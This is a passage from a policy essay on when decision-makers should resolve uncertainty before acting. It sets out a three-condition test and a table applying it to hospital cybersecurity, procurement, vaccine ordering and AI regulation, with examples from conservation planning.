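Regulators can also act in stages. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) suggests that they might tighten safety standards when interim tests indicate dangerous capabilities, without waiting for final results or for studies of the exact probability of harm. A hospital group could likewise disconnect what it can easily do without as soon as AISI's first results appear.

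### A test for learning first

Resolving uncertainty is the best use of the next pound or month when all of these conditions hold:

1. *The choice is live.* At least one plausible answer would change what the planner buys, and the planner could afford to follow it. *Managing uncertainty in movement knowledge for environmental decisions* gives an example where this condition usually fails. Better biological knowledge of koalas would be worth its cost only with an extremely large budget and a long time frame, because only then could managers pay for measures such as restoring habitat.
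2. *The question has an answer in time.* The planner must have time left to build the defence after the answer arrives. If a test takes three months and the defence nine, the answer is useful only against a threat more than a year away.
3. *The defence is costly or hard to undo.* The planner can simply try a cheap, reversible measure and stop if it doesn't work. *Choosing optimal trigger points for ex situ, in toto conservation* studies an extreme case, taking every surviving member of a species into captivity. Managers who hold off can learn whether milder measures are working, but they risk a further decline in the meantime.

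The next table applies the conditions to some typical decisions.

| Decision | Live choice? | Answer in time? | Costly or hard to undo? | Sensible order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster updates and tested backups | No, every plausible forecast supports them | Not needed | No | Act now |
| Replacing old servers that face the internet | Hardly, because most attackers would exploit them | No | Yes | Act now |
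| Letting software disconnect infected machines | Yes | Yes, from a trial on one ward | No | Act on a small scale, then learn |
| Signing a five-year contract for one of two detection systems | Yes | Yes, from a three-month comparison while the old system runs | Yes | Learn first |
| Ordering a vaccine against pathogen A or B | Yes | Uncertain | Yes | Harden now while learning |

Governments can wait longer to act on some consequences of AI. Sarma and colleagues suggest matching the timing of action to the kind of evidence available. Governments can adjust workforce policy once they see changes in jobs and productivity, but they should adjust security measures in response to new capabilities.

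The vaccine is the hardest case because nobody knows whether the forecast will arrive before the pathogen. The ministry can install clean air, set aside money for a vaccine and fix a latest date for the decision, as Martin and colleagues do for the abalone. If the forecast hasn't arrived by then, the ministry decides using the probabilities it has. If the probability of A is 60%, below the two-thirds threshold, it keeps the clean air and releases the vaccine money for something else.
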